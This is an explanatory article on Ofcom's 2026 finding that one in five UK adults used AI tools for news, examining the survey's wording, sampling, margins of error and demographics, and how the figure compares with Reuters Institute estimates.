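# Ofcom's 2026 finding that one in five UK adults use AI for news

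## What did Ofcom report in September 2026?

On 15 September 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported that 21% of UK adults (people aged 16 or over) had used AI tools for news in the past month. The most popular tool was ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which 13% of adults said they had used for news. Both figures appear in Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) and come from its News Consumption Survey, an annual survey of how people get news and what they think of it.

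Ofcom had not asked about AI in the survey before, as Ponsford noted in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026), an article for the trade publication Press Gazette, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 21%. A chart caption in the article describes AI apps as a growing source of news. That may well be true, but the survey can't show growth because Ofcom has asked the question only once.

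The one-in-five figure is a share of all UK adults, including the many who never use AI. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, published in April 2026, found that 54% of adults used AI tools for any purpose, so roughly two in five users of AI tools use them for news. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, published in November 2026, put the share of adults using AI chatbots at two thirds, which would lower the ratio to about one in three. These are rough estimates because they combine separate pieces of research, and the April figure is the better comparison because it is closer in time to the news interviews. On either estimate, most people who use AI do not report using it for news.

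### Ofcom and its news survey

Ofcom regulates television, radio, video on demand, telecoms, wireless services and the post, and under the Online Safety Act it also works to make online services safer. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that the old Ofcom dealt with telecoms competition and broadcasting standards, and that online safety had transformed it within three years and added about 450 staff (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

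The news survey is part of the older, broadcasting side of this work. Ofcom's regulatory duties include monitoring how people use television, radio, print and online news, and what they think of it, according to its *News Consumption Technical Report for Adults*, the methods document for the 2025 edition. The survey has run every year since 2013. It began as a set of questions in a face-to-face omnibus, a questionnaire shared by several clients.

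A new Royal Charter, the document that sets out the BBC's purposes and how it is governed, then moved regulation of the BBC from the BBC Trust to Ofcom, which now has to hold the corporation to account for fulfilling its mission. Ofcom reasoned that to do this meaningfully, it needed to know, among other things, what audiences thought of the BBC's performance. In 2017 it therefore set out to commission a purpose-built survey that would include the existing news questions and add new ones about the BBC.

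According to Ofcom's *Annex Methodologies* (2026), the survey is meant to monitor which platforms and sources people across the UK use for news, how important they consider different outlets and what they think of individual providers. Ofcom included AI tools as one more route to news, alongside BBC One and Facebook, but did not design the survey as a study of AI.

A different part of Ofcom researches AI use in general. The regulator has a duty to promote and research media literacy, broadly people's ability to use and understand media. Ofcom's *Adults' media use and attitudes report 2026* (2026) is part of that research and draws largely on different surveys from the news research. The two are easy to confuse because Ofcom publishes both and both give percentages of UK adults who use AI.

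Ofcom had already released the news data before September. Its *Statistical release calendar 2026* (2026), which lists the survey among the regulator's official statistics, gives 14 May as the publication date for the questionnaire, the data tables and a file of each respondent's answers. In July, Ofcom's *Media Nations 2026* (2026), a review of the media sector that fulfils a reporting duty under the Communications Act 2003, gave some initial findings on news and promised in-depth research later in the year. Ofcom published that research on 15 September, along with material on local media and on how people followed the 2026 elections. Its *News in a changing media landscape* (2026) collects all of this in one place. The interviews took place between November 2025 and March 2026, so the newest answers were more than five months old when headlines reported what Britons were "now" doing.

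### The terms behind the number

Someone who wants to know who won a by-election could go directly to a news publisher, meaning an organisation that produces news, by opening the BBC News website. She could also ask an AI tool, meaning an app or service such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini that writes answers to users' questions. Some surveys call these tools chatbots.

Or she could type the candidates' names into Google and find a paragraph above the usual links that gives the result. This is an AI search summary, which Google calls an AI Overview. ICTbusiness' *UK Users Are Turning to AI Search* reports Ofcom's finding that about 30% of keyword searches bring up an AI-supported answer. The searcher did not ask for one and may barely notice who or what wrote it. It is hard to guess whether she would later tell an interviewer that she had used an AI app or service for news,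 and this matters a good deal for how much news use of AI a survey picks up.

Online intermediaries are services that pass on other organisations' news. They include search engines, AI tools, social networks and news aggregators such as Apple News, which gather stories from many publishers. AI tools fit this category a little awkwardly. Ofcom's glossary defines intermediaries as services that help to distribute publishers' content "rather than producing and distributing their own news content", and gives search engines, aggregators, social media and video-sharing platforms as examples. Ofcom includes AI tools a page later, where it explains its figure for the use of intermediaries as a whole.

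The hesitation is understandable, because an AI tool writes new sentences from publishers' work instead of showing a headline and a link as a search engine does. Its user reads a text no newsroom has seen. As 久遠 (2026) observed in *英国成人の21%がAIでニュース接触 Ofcom調査、ChatGPT利用は13%*, a report for the Japanese trade site Media Innovation, the tool rebuilds information before the reader has seen the publisher's article or brand. Still, the classification is defensible, because the tool relies on reporting done by others.

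The last term, reach, matters most for understanding the 21%. Reach is the share of people who used a source at least once in a stated period, however briefly. Some measures set a minimum. Barb, which measures British television audiences, counts a viewer as reached after three consecutive minutes, while Ofcom normally requires fifteen, so the same evening's viewing yields two different reach figures. Surveys of news habits usually rely on people's own reports of what they used. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford that runs a large international news survey, asks people to tick every brand they have used for news in the last week, so the percentages in the institute's *United Kingdom* do not add up to 100. Ofcom takes a similar approach in its news survey, but asks about the past month and encourages people to include incidental exposure, meaning news they came across without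 looking for it.

A news source can reach many people but take up little of their time. Publishers' own websites and apps reach 57% of UK adults in a month, but publisher websites account for only eight of the 72 minutes a day that Ofcom estimates the average adult spends on news, according to Ponsford.

### "Keep up", "use" and "access"

Ofcom published its announcement, *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), at one minute past midnight on 15 September. The summary line goes slightly further than the headline, stating that one in five adults use tools such as ChatGPT "to keep up to date with the latest news". In the *News Report* itself, Ofcom put the finding more plainly, writing that "21% report using AI tools for news". Press Gazette used the phrase "access news". Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news* (2026) used "access" in the headline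 and "follow the latest news" in the opening sentence.

These phrases differ in how regular a habit they describe. One person might ask Gemini for the morning's headlines every day on the train, while another might have asked ChatGPT a single question in February about why petrol had gone up. Both can truthfully say they used an AI tool for news in the past month, so they count equally towards the 21%, but only the first uses AI to keep up with the news.

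A monthly reach figure therefore can't show that people use AI to "keep up" with the news, as the headline puts it. Many of the people in the 21%, perhaps most, may do so, but they were only asked about the past month. Respondents were also told to include incidental exposure, which covers someone who asks an AI tool about flights to Rome and learns of an airport strike without trying to keep up with the news.

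The sentence in the *News Report* is also better because it includes the word "report", which reminds readers that people are describing their own behaviour from memory. The announcement omits the word and presents it as fact that one in five Brits are using AI.

"Access" is closer to the evidence. Ponsford's opening line describes people using AI apps "as a source of news", but in the *News Report* Ofcom reserves "source" for organisations that create news stories, as distinct from the places where people find them. By that definition ChatGPT is not a source, and if its answer about the by-election rests on a BBC article, the source is the BBC. Press Gazette's looser usage is acceptable in ordinary English. The survey did not find that a fifth of adults had replaced newspapers and broadcasters with AI, though a reader who takes the phrase literally may think so. Only 5% of adults get their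 news solely through online intermediaries, and that figure covers intermediaries of every kind.

The Japanese headline may be the most exact. 久遠 used the phrase *nyūsu sesshoku*, roughly "contact with news", which is what a monthly reach figure measures.

### Ian Macrae's interpretation

Interpreting the results, Ian Macrae, Ofcom's director of market intelligence, argued that in an "always on" environment most people do not go looking for news, which instead reaches them through online intermediaries increasingly powered by AI. He added that people remain discerning about which sources they trust, even though the way they discover news is changing. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported his statement, and 中国侨网 carried the report as *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*.

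The survey gives the first of these claims fair support. In the month before they were surveyed, 73% of adults got news through an online intermediary, while 57% went directly to a publisher's website or app. These shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% of adults did both.

Macrae's description of news reaching people who haven't looked for it only partly fits AI tools. A social media feed shows stories to anyone who opens it, but ChatGPT, in its basic form, responds to questions, so someone who gets news from it has gone looking. His description fits AI better when it works inside another service, such as a search engine that puts a summary above its links. If he is right about the trend, the 21% figure could understate how much of the news people see has passed through AI, because people who saw news this way had no particular reason to think of themselves as users of an AI tool.

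His second claim, about discernment, is harder to assess. Some evidence supports it. The BBC remains the most widely used news provider, reaching 77% of adults, and 56% of adults said they trusted news articles written by AI less than those written by people. But people may be less discerning in practice than they are when answering an interviewer. Of the routes to news that people rated for trustworthiness, accuracy and impartiality, social media and video-sharing platforms came last and AI services second to last, according to Ofcom, yet 60% of adults get news from social media and video-sharing platforms.

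AI tools can also make it harder than older intermediaries do for people to judge news by its publisher. A BBC clip on Facebook usually carries the BBC's name, so a viewer who trusts the BBC but distrusts Facebook can take both opinions into account. An AI tool can blend several publishers' reporting into one paragraph with a uniform tone. Users can then apply their views about which publishers to trust only if the answer makes clear whose reporting it contains and they check.

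## How was the survey done, and how firm is the 21%?

The research agency Critical Research surveyed 5,397 adults for Ofcom between the start of November 2025 and the end of March 2026. According to Ofcom's *Methodologies* (2026), 3,718 of them answered online and 1,679 spoke to an interviewer face to face.

Face-to-face interviews are slow and expensive, but they reach people who rarely or never go online and so seldom turn up in online surveys. Ofcom gave this as a reason for using both methods in the technical report for the 2025 edition. When the pandemic disrupted home visits, STRAT7 Jigsaw, the agency that then ran the survey, telephoned people to keep them in the survey. People who rarely or never go online are also the least likely to use AI, so Ofcom's figure would probably have been higher than 21% if it had surveyed only internet users.

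People who answer surveys online also differ from the rest of the population in more than having an internet connection. In earlier editions, they tended to have more devices at home and a wider range of interests than people interviewed in person. People with more devices are presumably also more likely to have tried an AI tool. STRAT7 Jigsaw corrected for the differences in devices and interests by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembles the population.

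The mix of online and face-to-face interviews can change the result, and Ofcom has shifted that mix from 60:40 to 70:30 in favour of online. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25% of online respondents and 12% of face-to-face respondents use AI for news. A 60:40 mix gives 19.8% and a 70:30 mix gives 21.1%, even if nobody's habits have changed. Weighting should remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it, because two people of the same age, sex and social grade can differ a lot in their enthusiasm for technology.

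### The question

Respondents were asked which of a list of services, if any, they had "seen or heard news on in the last month", according to the question wording in Ofcom's *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026). A reminder said this included news "that you just happen to see or hear" as well as news they actively watch or listen to. Ofcom adds that it means all types of news, such as recent events in politics, sport, entertainment, celebrities, the local area and the wider world.

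Questions D1 to D22 all use this wording, with a placeholder for the type of media. The AI question appears to follow the same pattern, since Ponsford describes Ofcom as asking people whether they had used AI to access news over the past month. The phrase "seen or heard news on" suits BBC One better than a chatbot, but the meaning is clear enough. Someone who asked ChatGPT whether Arsenal had won, or why a singer had cancelled a tour, should answer yes, though many people would not have thought of either as news without the reminder.

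The old question was much vaguer. Heather Dansie, research and insight director at Newsworks, the marketing body for Britain's national newspapers, quoted it in The Media Leader's *Dear Ofcom*: "Which of the following platforms do you use for news nowadays?" "Nowadays" has no start date and suggests a habit, so someone who asked Gemini about one news story in January could reasonably leave it out. The new wording in effect asks about any use within the month rather than habitual use, so she should include Gemini if January falls within that month.

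Ofcom also changed when the interviews take place. For the 2025 edition, STRAT7 Jigsaw interviewed people in two periods, from 5 November to 6 December 2024 and from 3 to 28 March 2025. The first began on the day of the US presidential election, so it probably wasn't a typical month for news. Critical Research now interviews people continuously with monthly targets, so a single big story has less influence on the results. Ofcom says the change is meant to capture fluctuations throughout the year. The 2026 figures don't do that yet, because they cover only five months of autumn and winter.

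The 21% is also an average over those five months. If use of AI for news was rising at the time, the share was below 21% in November and above it by March.

### Would an AI search summary count?

The printed wording does not settle this. The woman who looked up the by-election on Google and read only the AI Overview could honestly name the search engine, an AI tool or both. Her answer would depend on how the questionnaire describes the AI options, but *Media Nations* prints a placeholder where that description would be.

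Ofcom's other material doesn't settle whether the 21% includes AI search summaries. The 13% figure for ChatGPT suggests that people chose from named services, and Ponsford calls these "AI apps", which would exclude search summaries. But in *Media Nations*, Ofcom gave search engines and AI a single trust rating, as though they were one route to news.

Most people in her position probably named Google search, since that is what they had opened. If so, the 21% consists mainly of people who went to a chatbot. This is a judgement about how people answer surveys, though, and a question that named search summaries would test it.

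### The margin of error

Any sample can differ from the population by chance. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 5,397) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. Here 0.21 is the share who said yes, 0.79 is the share who did not, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors either side of the average that takes in 95% of a normal distribution. If Ofcom could repeat the survey many times with fresh random samples of this size, about 95 in every 100 results would fall within 1.1 points of the true share.

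Weighting widens the margin of error because, when some answers count more than others, the sample carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. Ofcom calculated that the roughly 4,570 interviews in the 2025 edition had an effective sample size of 2,458, or 54% of the actual number. If the same ratio held in 2026, the 5,397 interviews would have an effective sample size of about 2,900 and the margin of error would be 1.5 points, which gives a range of roughly 19.5% to 22.5%.

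That is probably a little pessimistic. Part of the loss comes from interviewing extra people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so that each nation has enough respondents to analyse separately, and then giving their answers less weight. The three nations have roughly 16% of the population but supplied about 42% of the interviews in 2025 and a third in 2026 (600 each). The 2026 sample therefore needs less correction for these extra interviews.

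The margins are wider for smaller groups. Ofcom interviewed 981 people aged 25 to 34, and 37% of them reported using AI for news. The simple formula gives that figure a margin of three points, or about four with a similar allowance for weighting.

All of this assumes random selection, which Ofcom's survey only approximates. In the 2025 edition, interviewers worked in small areas chosen by stratified sampling, typically of about 125 addresses, but within each area they filled quotas by age, sex and social grade. The online sample also used quotas. The formula can't measure the error that arises if people who agree to take part are unusual in ways the quotas miss. Still, chance alone is unlikely to change the "one in five" finding.

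### What the new wording did to the numbers

The redesign affected the results much more than sampling error could. Ofcom acknowledges that reported news consumption is higher on every platform under the new approach. The BBC's reach rose from 67% of adults in Ofcom's 2025 findings to 77% a year later. The figure for newspapers, in print or online, was 34% in the 2025 edition of *Media Nations*, according to The Media Leader's *Only one-third of Brits consume information via news brands*, and is now 44%. Each rise is more than six times the 1.5-point margin of error.

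The share of adults who get news from any source was 96% in both years, so the redesign did not uncover more news users. People did, however, name more of the places where they had come across news.

It's hard to believe that a tenth of the country started reading newspapers in a year, and *Media Nations* itself contains evidence against it. In a separate industry survey it cites, IPA TouchPoints, the share of adults who read a printed newspaper at least monthly fell from 41% in 2019 to 21% in 2026. Ofcom's own news question, in the same report, gives 33% for printed newspapers. TouchPoints leaves out Northern Ireland, but that is far too small to explain a 12-point gap. More likely, Ofcom counts people who saw some news in a newspaper, perhaps a front page on a shop counter, while TouchPoints counts people who read one.

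The AI figure under the old question is unknown, but the changes for other sources give some idea of how much the redesign may have raised it. If it rose in the same proportion as the BBC's figure, the old question would have produced about 18%. If it rose in the same proportion as the figure for newspapers, that would have been about 16%, and if it rose by ten points, as both of those did, 11%. These figures are too rough to quote, because some of the change for the BBC and newspapers may be real and the new wording may have affected AI differently. All three are below the range that sampling error allows around the 21%.

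The redesigned survey's inclusion of chance encounters with news should add less to the AI figure, because people mostly have to ask a chatbot something before it gives them any news. But the wider definition of news could add a good deal, since people ask about things like football results and celebrity gossip in passing and wouldn't describe that as using AI for news.

Ofcom has been inconsistent about whether readers can compare the new figures with older ones. It states in its methods annex that direct comparison with previous years is "not possible", and a chart note in *Media Nations* describes the data as not comparable. In the *News Report*, published seven weeks later, Ofcom advises only "caution" and suggests that the overall patterns are still informative when compared with those of 2025. It also makes such comparisons itself, writing that YouTube is growing rapidly as a place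 for news and that Facebook's lead over it has halved since 2025.

The annex's position is stronger, because Ofcom changed the definition, the time period, the fieldwork, the online share and the agency together, so nobody can tell how much of any difference comes from each change and how much is real. Comparing the gap between two services is somewhat safer than comparing their levels, because the new wording raised both, but only if it raised them by about the same amount. A question about news people happen to see could easily raise YouTube's figure more than Facebook's, or the reverse.

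When Ofcom changed the survey's method in 2018, it likewise told readers not to compare the results directly with earlier ones. The next edition will allow the first fair comparison for the AI figure, provided Ofcom keeps the question the same.

### The newspapers' complaint

Dansie's column appeared in summer 2025, shortly after Ofcom had reported the 34% figure for newspapers. Her employer, Newsworks, has an obvious interest in the matter because it helps newspapers sell advertising, which they do on the size of their audience, but her argument still deserves attention. She pointed out that the word "news" makes people think of hard news, while newspapers also publish a great deal about food, music and relationships. In its summary of the column, Newsworks said the old question left unclear whether digital and audio versions count as using a newspaper, and whether sport or showbusiness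 counts as news.

She supported this with research by Newsworks, which asked young people where they got their news. Only 16% named news brands online. Newsworks then looked at data from Ipsos iris, which records what people do on their devices, covering six million web addresses visited by people aged 15 to 29. In those data, 72% had read something from a news publisher. She also cited Pamco, the newspaper industry's own audience measure, which combines a questionnaire with tracking data. By that measure, 80% of UK adults read news brands every month.

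Much of the gap between 16% and 72% probably comes from differences in what was counted, not from poor memory. The question "Where do you get your news?" prompts people to name their usual source, while the click data count anyone who opened a publisher's page, even for a celebrity story. A 20-year-old who follows politics on TikTok and once clicked on a tabloid story about a footballer's divorce would be in the 72% but not the 16%, even if she remembered everything. Dansie's evidence is strongest in showing how much a definition can change a figure.

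The redesign answers most of her complaint about the definition of news. Ofcom now tells people that news about sport, entertainment and celebrities counts, asks about a fixed month, and asks them to include what they came across by chance. Its list of examples still leaves out recipes and dating advice, so a gap with Pamco was always likely to persist, and at 44% against 80% it is still very large. Ofcom can't have made these changes simply in reply to her, because its new survey began that same summer.

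She also complained that Ofcom counted too few people. For AI in 2026, the more natural worry is that a broad question led Ofcom to count too many, or at least to include some people who had only trivial contact with AI news.

### Memory, and the plan to track behaviour

She also raised the problem of recall, which the redesign mostly doesn't solve. A fixed month may help people remember, but Ofcom still depends on what they can recall and are willing to report.

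Ofcom has known about the weakness for some time. Ipsos' *Assessing Diversity of Media Consumption* describes two studies Ipsos carried out for Ofcom, which combined records of what people did online with what they said about it. According to Ipsos, people remember online news poorly, often consume it without noticing and credit it to the wrong source. Ipsos sells this kind of measurement, so it has a reason to stress the failings of ordinary surveys. But the basic claim is plausible, since a reader who follows a Facebook link to a newspaper article may later remember only Facebook.

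Ofcom's interest in this long predates chatbots. It has to review media ownership rules, and for that it measures how many independent voices people actually hear. In *Measuring media plurality*, an annex on its method, Ofcom singled out online intermediaries as an emerging challenge.

People may misremember their use of AI tools in ways that raise or lower the 21%. Some may forget a ten-second exchange with Copilot at work, or remember an AI Overview as "something I saw on Google", and both mistakes lower the figure. Others may recall a conversation from before Christmas as having happened within the past month, which raises the figure. Survey researchers call this error telescoping. People who have heard a lot about ChatGPT may also be quick to say yes when an interviewer mentions it. No one has measured how these errors balance out in Ofcom's survey, so it is unknown whether they make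 the figure too high or too low, or by how much.

Ofcom plans to explore passive monitoring, which means recording what people do on their devices instead of asking them, and promises to share findings in future reports. Its economists have already used such data in a February 2025 paper, listed on Ofcom's *Attitudes to news* research page. They used software to classify the topic of every news article read by a sample of people whose internet use was tracked for one month in 2021.

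That approach works for articles because each has its own web address and a text that researchers can look up. A conversation with an AI tool has no public text, so a log might show that someone spent four minutes on ChatGPT on Budget day, but not whether she asked about income tax or a recipe. To find out, Ofcom would need permission to read the conversation or would have to ask her.

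## Who gets news from AI tools, and how does that compare with other routes?

People aged 25 to 34 are the most likely to get news from AI tools. Ponsford reported that 37% of them had done so in the past month, compared with 21% of all adults. Ofcom also found higher use in the AB group, the top band of the UK's occupation-based social grades, which covers households headed by managers and professionals.

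People aged 35 and over account for at least 9.5 of the 21 percentage points, although younger adults have higher rates and Ofcom describes this use as "concentrated among younger adults". People aged 25 to 34 have the highest rate, 37%, and made up 18% of the sample, so they account for about 6.7 points. People aged 16 to 24 are roughly 13% of UK adults and their rate is no higher than 37%, so they add at most 4.8 points.

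On these figures, at least 45% of the people who get news from AI tools are 35 or older, and at least one in seven people in that age group gets news this way. These estimates are rough because they rely on the sample's age mix before weighting, but the error would have to be large for only young people to be getting news from AI.

### Why 25 to 34s lead, and not the youngest adults

The youngest adults are the most likely to use AI tools for any purpose. In its April 2026 research on media habits, Ofcom found that 79% of people aged 16 to 24 used them, compared with 74% of those aged 25 to 34 and 54% of all adults. If use for news followed the same pattern, 16 to 24s would also be the most likely to get news from AI.

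Roughly two in five adults who use AI use it for news. Among AI users aged 25 to 34 the share is half (37 out of 74), and among those aged 16 to 24 it must be below 47%. The figures come from different surveys, so small gaps between these shares mean little. Still, people aged 25 to 34 appear more likely than the average adult to use AI at all, and the AI users among them appear more likely to use it for news. These two differences seem to contribute about equally to the age group's higher use of AI for news.

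People aged 25 to 34 also use more news sources overall. Telecompaper reports that they use an average of 18 a month, compared with about 12 for all adults. That is 50% more, while their rate of AI use for news is about 75% higher than average. People who name more sources are more likely to name any given one, including ChatGPT, so a good part of this age group's higher rate may have little to do with AI.

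Social media may be part of the explanation for 16 to 24s. In that age group, 78% got news from social media and video-sharing platforms, compared with 60% of all adults, and people who already see the day's stories there have less reason to ask a chatbot for them.

### Social grade, sex and nation

Social grade depends on the occupation of the household's chief earner, not income. 中国侨网, carrying the Xinhua report, described the AB group as better-off households, which is close but not exact. A self-employed plumber may well earn more than a junior hospital doctor, but only the doctor would normally count as AB.

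Occupation seems a better explanation for the AB result than income. Income would most obviously matter through paid subscriptions to AI tools, but the free versions also answer questions about the news. Managers and professionals tend to work at a screen, often with an AI tool that their employer has installed, and asking it about an interest rate decision takes no extra effort. They may also follow the news more closely than other people do. If so, they would use most routes to news more than others, and we could learn little about AI in particular from the AB result.

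In its overview, Ofcom highlights age and social grade but does not mention sex or nation, where the differences may be smaller. Sample sizes also limit comparisons between the four nations. With 600 interviews each in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, a figure of about 21% has a margin of error of more than three points before any allowance for weighting. Two of these nations would have to differ by nearly five points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

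### ChatGPT and the other tools

ChatGPT's 13% is also a share of all adults, and is equivalent to roughly 62% of people who use AI for news. The other 38%, or 8% of all adults, used only other tools for news. The total share using other tools is probably higher, since some people are likely to have used both ChatGPT and another tool, such as Gemini.

ChatGPT therefore leads but does not dominate. Its rivals have the advantage of being built into products people already use, with Google's Gemini in Android phones and Microsoft's Copilot in Windows. Some of the 8% may have counted an AI search summary as an AI tool.

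ChatGPT is some way behind Facebook, which reaches 39% of adults with news in a month, and YouTube, which reaches 33%. Both have had well over a decade to become places where people come across news.

### Children aged 12 to 15

Ofcom also runs an online-only survey about news among children aged 12 to 15. Its summary of their habits covers social media, television and publishers' websites but gives no figure for AI tools. Among these children, 78% get news from social media and video-sharing platforms, the same share as among 16 to 24s. TikTok reaches 42% of the children with news, YouTube 38% and television 39%. Only 16% go directly to a news organisation's website or app, compared with 57% of adults.

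Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports Ofcom's finding that 81% of 11 to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the past six months, compared with 64% of adults. More than half of the children who use chatbots do so for homework or hobbies.

The adult ratio is not a sound basis for concluding that a quarter or more of these children get news from AI. Children aged 12 to 15 are mainly interested in news about music, film, celebrities and sport, and they can find plenty of it on TikTok. But a homework question about an election or a war could easily produce an answer that contains news, and a 13-year-old might not think of it as news.

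### AI tools beside the other routes

The table gives the share of UK adults who used each route to news at least once in the past month. 久遠 reported the television figure, and the others are in the *News Report*.

| Route to news | Share of adults | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Any online route | 82% | Publishers' own sites and apps, and all online intermediaries |
| Television | 79% | News on any channel |
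| Any online intermediary | 73% | Social media, video-sharing platforms, search engines, aggregators and AI tools |
| Social media and video-sharing platforms | 60% | Facebook, YouTube and similar services |
| Publishers' own websites and apps | 57% | Direct visits, for example to the BBC News app |
| AI tools | 21% | ChatGPT and others |
| News aggregators | 17% | Google News, Apple News and similar services |

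Far fewer UK adults get news from AI tools than from television or social media, but more get it from AI tools than from news aggregators. The four-point gap between AI tools and aggregators is unlikely to be due to sampling error alone. It is striking because aggregators, unlike AI tools, exist to deliver news. Recall may exaggerate the gap a little, because people who tap a headline in their phone's feed may not realise they are using an aggregator, whereas they usually know when they have asked ChatGPT something.

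The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. The 73% includes AI tools, even though Ofcom's glossary leaves them out of its list of online intermediaries.

If 73% of adults used some intermediary and 60% used social media or video-sharing platforms, then 13% used only other kinds of intermediary, such as search engines or AI tools. Even if all of them used AI, the remaining AI news users, 8% of all adults, must also get news from social media or video-sharing platforms. The true overlap is probably much larger.

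### How many people depend on AI for news?

As far as the survey can show, very few adults get news from AI tools without also using a broadcaster or publisher. Only 5% of adults get news from online intermediaries alone, without any television, radio, print or direct visits to publishers. Even if all of them used AI tools, which is surely an overestimate, that would leave 16 percentage points of the 21% of adults who get news from AI. At least three-quarters of those who get news from AI therefore also get it from a broadcaster, a newspaper or a publisher's own site.

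The share of adults who get news only from AI must be smaller still, because two percentage points of the 5% are people who use only social media. That leaves at most 3% who could rely on AI alone, and that 3% also includes everyone who relies on search engines, aggregators or a mix of intermediaries.

These limits assume that Ofcom counted AI tools as intermediaries when it calculated the 5%. It probably did, since the figure directly follows those for AI tools and aggregators in the same passage. If it used the narrower glossary definition, the limits would be less reliable.

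International evidence also suggests that dependence is rare. MediaPost's *When AI chatbots become the trusted news source* reports that only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey said AI was their main source of news. The share is this low even though the question should cover more people than Ofcom's measure of exclusive use, since a main source need not be the only one.

The 21% figure still matters, because a person can watch the ten o'clock news every night and yet rely entirely on a chatbot to understand one complicated story, such as a change to pension rules. A monthly count of the routes people use to get news can't measure reliance on AI for a single story.

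### Time spent

The average adult spends 72 minutes a day on news, compared with an estimated 61 a year earlier, before the survey was redesigned. Online intermediaries account for 26 of those minutes, or 37% (a figure unrelated to the 37% of 25 to 34s who use AI for news). Television accounts for 18 minutes and publishers' own sites and apps for eight. The remaining 20 or so are presumably mostly radio and print.

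These are averages over all adults, including people who never use the route in question. Dividing by reach gives a rough figure for each route's users:

- online intermediaries: 26 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 36 minutes a day
- television: 18 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 23 minutes
- publishers' sites and apps: 8 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 14 minutes

Intermediaries and television have similar reach, but people who use intermediaries spend 50% more time on them than viewers spend on television. Publishers' sites reach nearly as many people as social media and video platforms, but visitors stay only briefly.

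There is no separate figure for the time people spend getting news from AI tools, because Ofcom's 26-minute estimate combines them with search engines, aggregators, social media and video-sharing platforms. The estimate therefore can't show whether AI takes up much of people's news time or almost none.

Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. If people who get news from AI tools spent an average of two minutes a day on it, the average across all adults would be 0.4 minutes, or less than 1% of the 72 minutes. At ten minutes a day, it would be 2.1 minutes, or about 3%. Ten minutes seems high for a group that includes people who asked one question in a month. Most of the 26 minutes is almost certainly spent on social media and video, where people scroll and watch for long stretches.

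However, time spent is also an imperfect measure of influence. A chatbot can summarise in 20 seconds what a reader would need five minutes to get from an article, so AI tools could account for a larger share of what people learn from news than of the time they spend on it.

### What the BBC's lead means

The BBC's monthly reach of 77% covers news on its television, radio and online services. ITV reaches 50%, while Sky and Global, the radio group that owns LBC, each reach about a third. The 21% for AI tools is not directly comparable with the BBC's figure, because AI tools are intermediaries and the BBC is a publisher. Someone who watches the BBC's evening bulletin and then asks Copilot to explain one of the stories counts towards both figures.

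The BBC's reach increases with age, while AI use decreases. The BBC reaches 66% of 16 to 24s and 87% of people aged 75 and over, and it is the most widely used news source even among the younger group.

Ofcom gives a second figure for the BBC's reach, 80%, which includes people who saw BBC News only on social media or video-sharing platforms. Including them raises the BBC's reach among 16 to 24s from 66% to 73%, but adds only three points overall, even though BBC News is the provider people most often report seeing on these platforms. Most people who see a BBC clip on Facebook also watch, hear or read the BBC somewhere else, so Ofcom had already counted them.

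(Another 80% is in circulation. Telecompaper's *Ofcom says BBC still meeting public service commitments* reports that eight in ten adults use the BBC's services every week, but that covers everything the BBC offers, including drama and sport. For news, the article repeats the monthly 77%.)

Neither the 77% nor the 80% includes people who saw BBC reporting only through an AI tool. Ofcom says the 80% includes exposure through social media and video-sharing platforms, but does not mention AI. The Xinhua report carried by 中国侨网 overstates what the 80% covers by describing it as people who got news originating from the BBC through any channel.

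The omitted audience can't be very large. If the BBC reaches AI users at the same rate as everyone else, about 4% of adults get news from AI tools and have no other contact with BBC news in a month. That figure could be a little higher, because AI users are younger than average and the BBC is less likely to reach young people. Only some of these adults will have received answers that drew on BBC reporting.

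This would be hard to measure because Ofcom would have to rely on ChatGPT users to have noticed which publishers, if any, an answer cited.

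## Why do other surveys find fewer people using AI for news, and is use growing?

In the same winter that Ofcom found 21% of UK adults had used AI tools for news, the Reuters Institute's annual international survey, the Digital News Report, put the UK figure at 4%. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 edition, reports that 10% of people across its markets had used AI chatbots for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. Tobitt (2026) noted in the Press Gazette article *Publishing trends for 2026* that the UK figure had not changed.

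No market in the survey had a lower figure than the UK. The US stayed at 6%, while Greece doubled to 12% and South Korea to 14%. The 10% average should be treated with some care because it includes countries where, unlike in the UK, an online survey can't reach a cross-section of the population. According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*, respondents in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English speakers. These people are presumably keener on chatbots than their compatriots.

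The 21% and 4% figures are probably both reasonable answers to different questions. The most obvious difference is that one covers a month and the other a week, but that probably explains less than half of the gap.

### Four surveys compared

The institute also has a series that deals only with AI. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that an average of 6% of people in six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) had used AI to get news in the past week, up from 3% in 2024. A year later the average for the same six countries was 9%, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an article about the newest edition. That edition, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026), also covers Australia, Finland and Norway.

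Simon's article gives no separate UK figure. With a six-country average of 9%, the UK figure could be 9%, or it could be 4% if the other five countries averaged 10%. The fieldwork dates in the table's last column come from fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a summary on a research notes site.

| | News Consumption Survey | Digital News Report 2026 | Generative AI and News Report 2025 | Generative AI and News Report 2026 |
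|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Ofcom | Reuters Institute | Reuters Institute | Reuters Institute |
| Interviews | November 2025 to March 2026 | Mid-January to end of February 2026 | 5 June to 15 July 2025 | 14 August to 28 September 2026 |
| Sample | 5,397 UK adults | Nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets | About 2,000 in each of six countries | About 2,000 in each of nine countries |
| Method | Online and face to face | Online | Online | Online |
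| Period | Past month | Past week | Past week | Past week |
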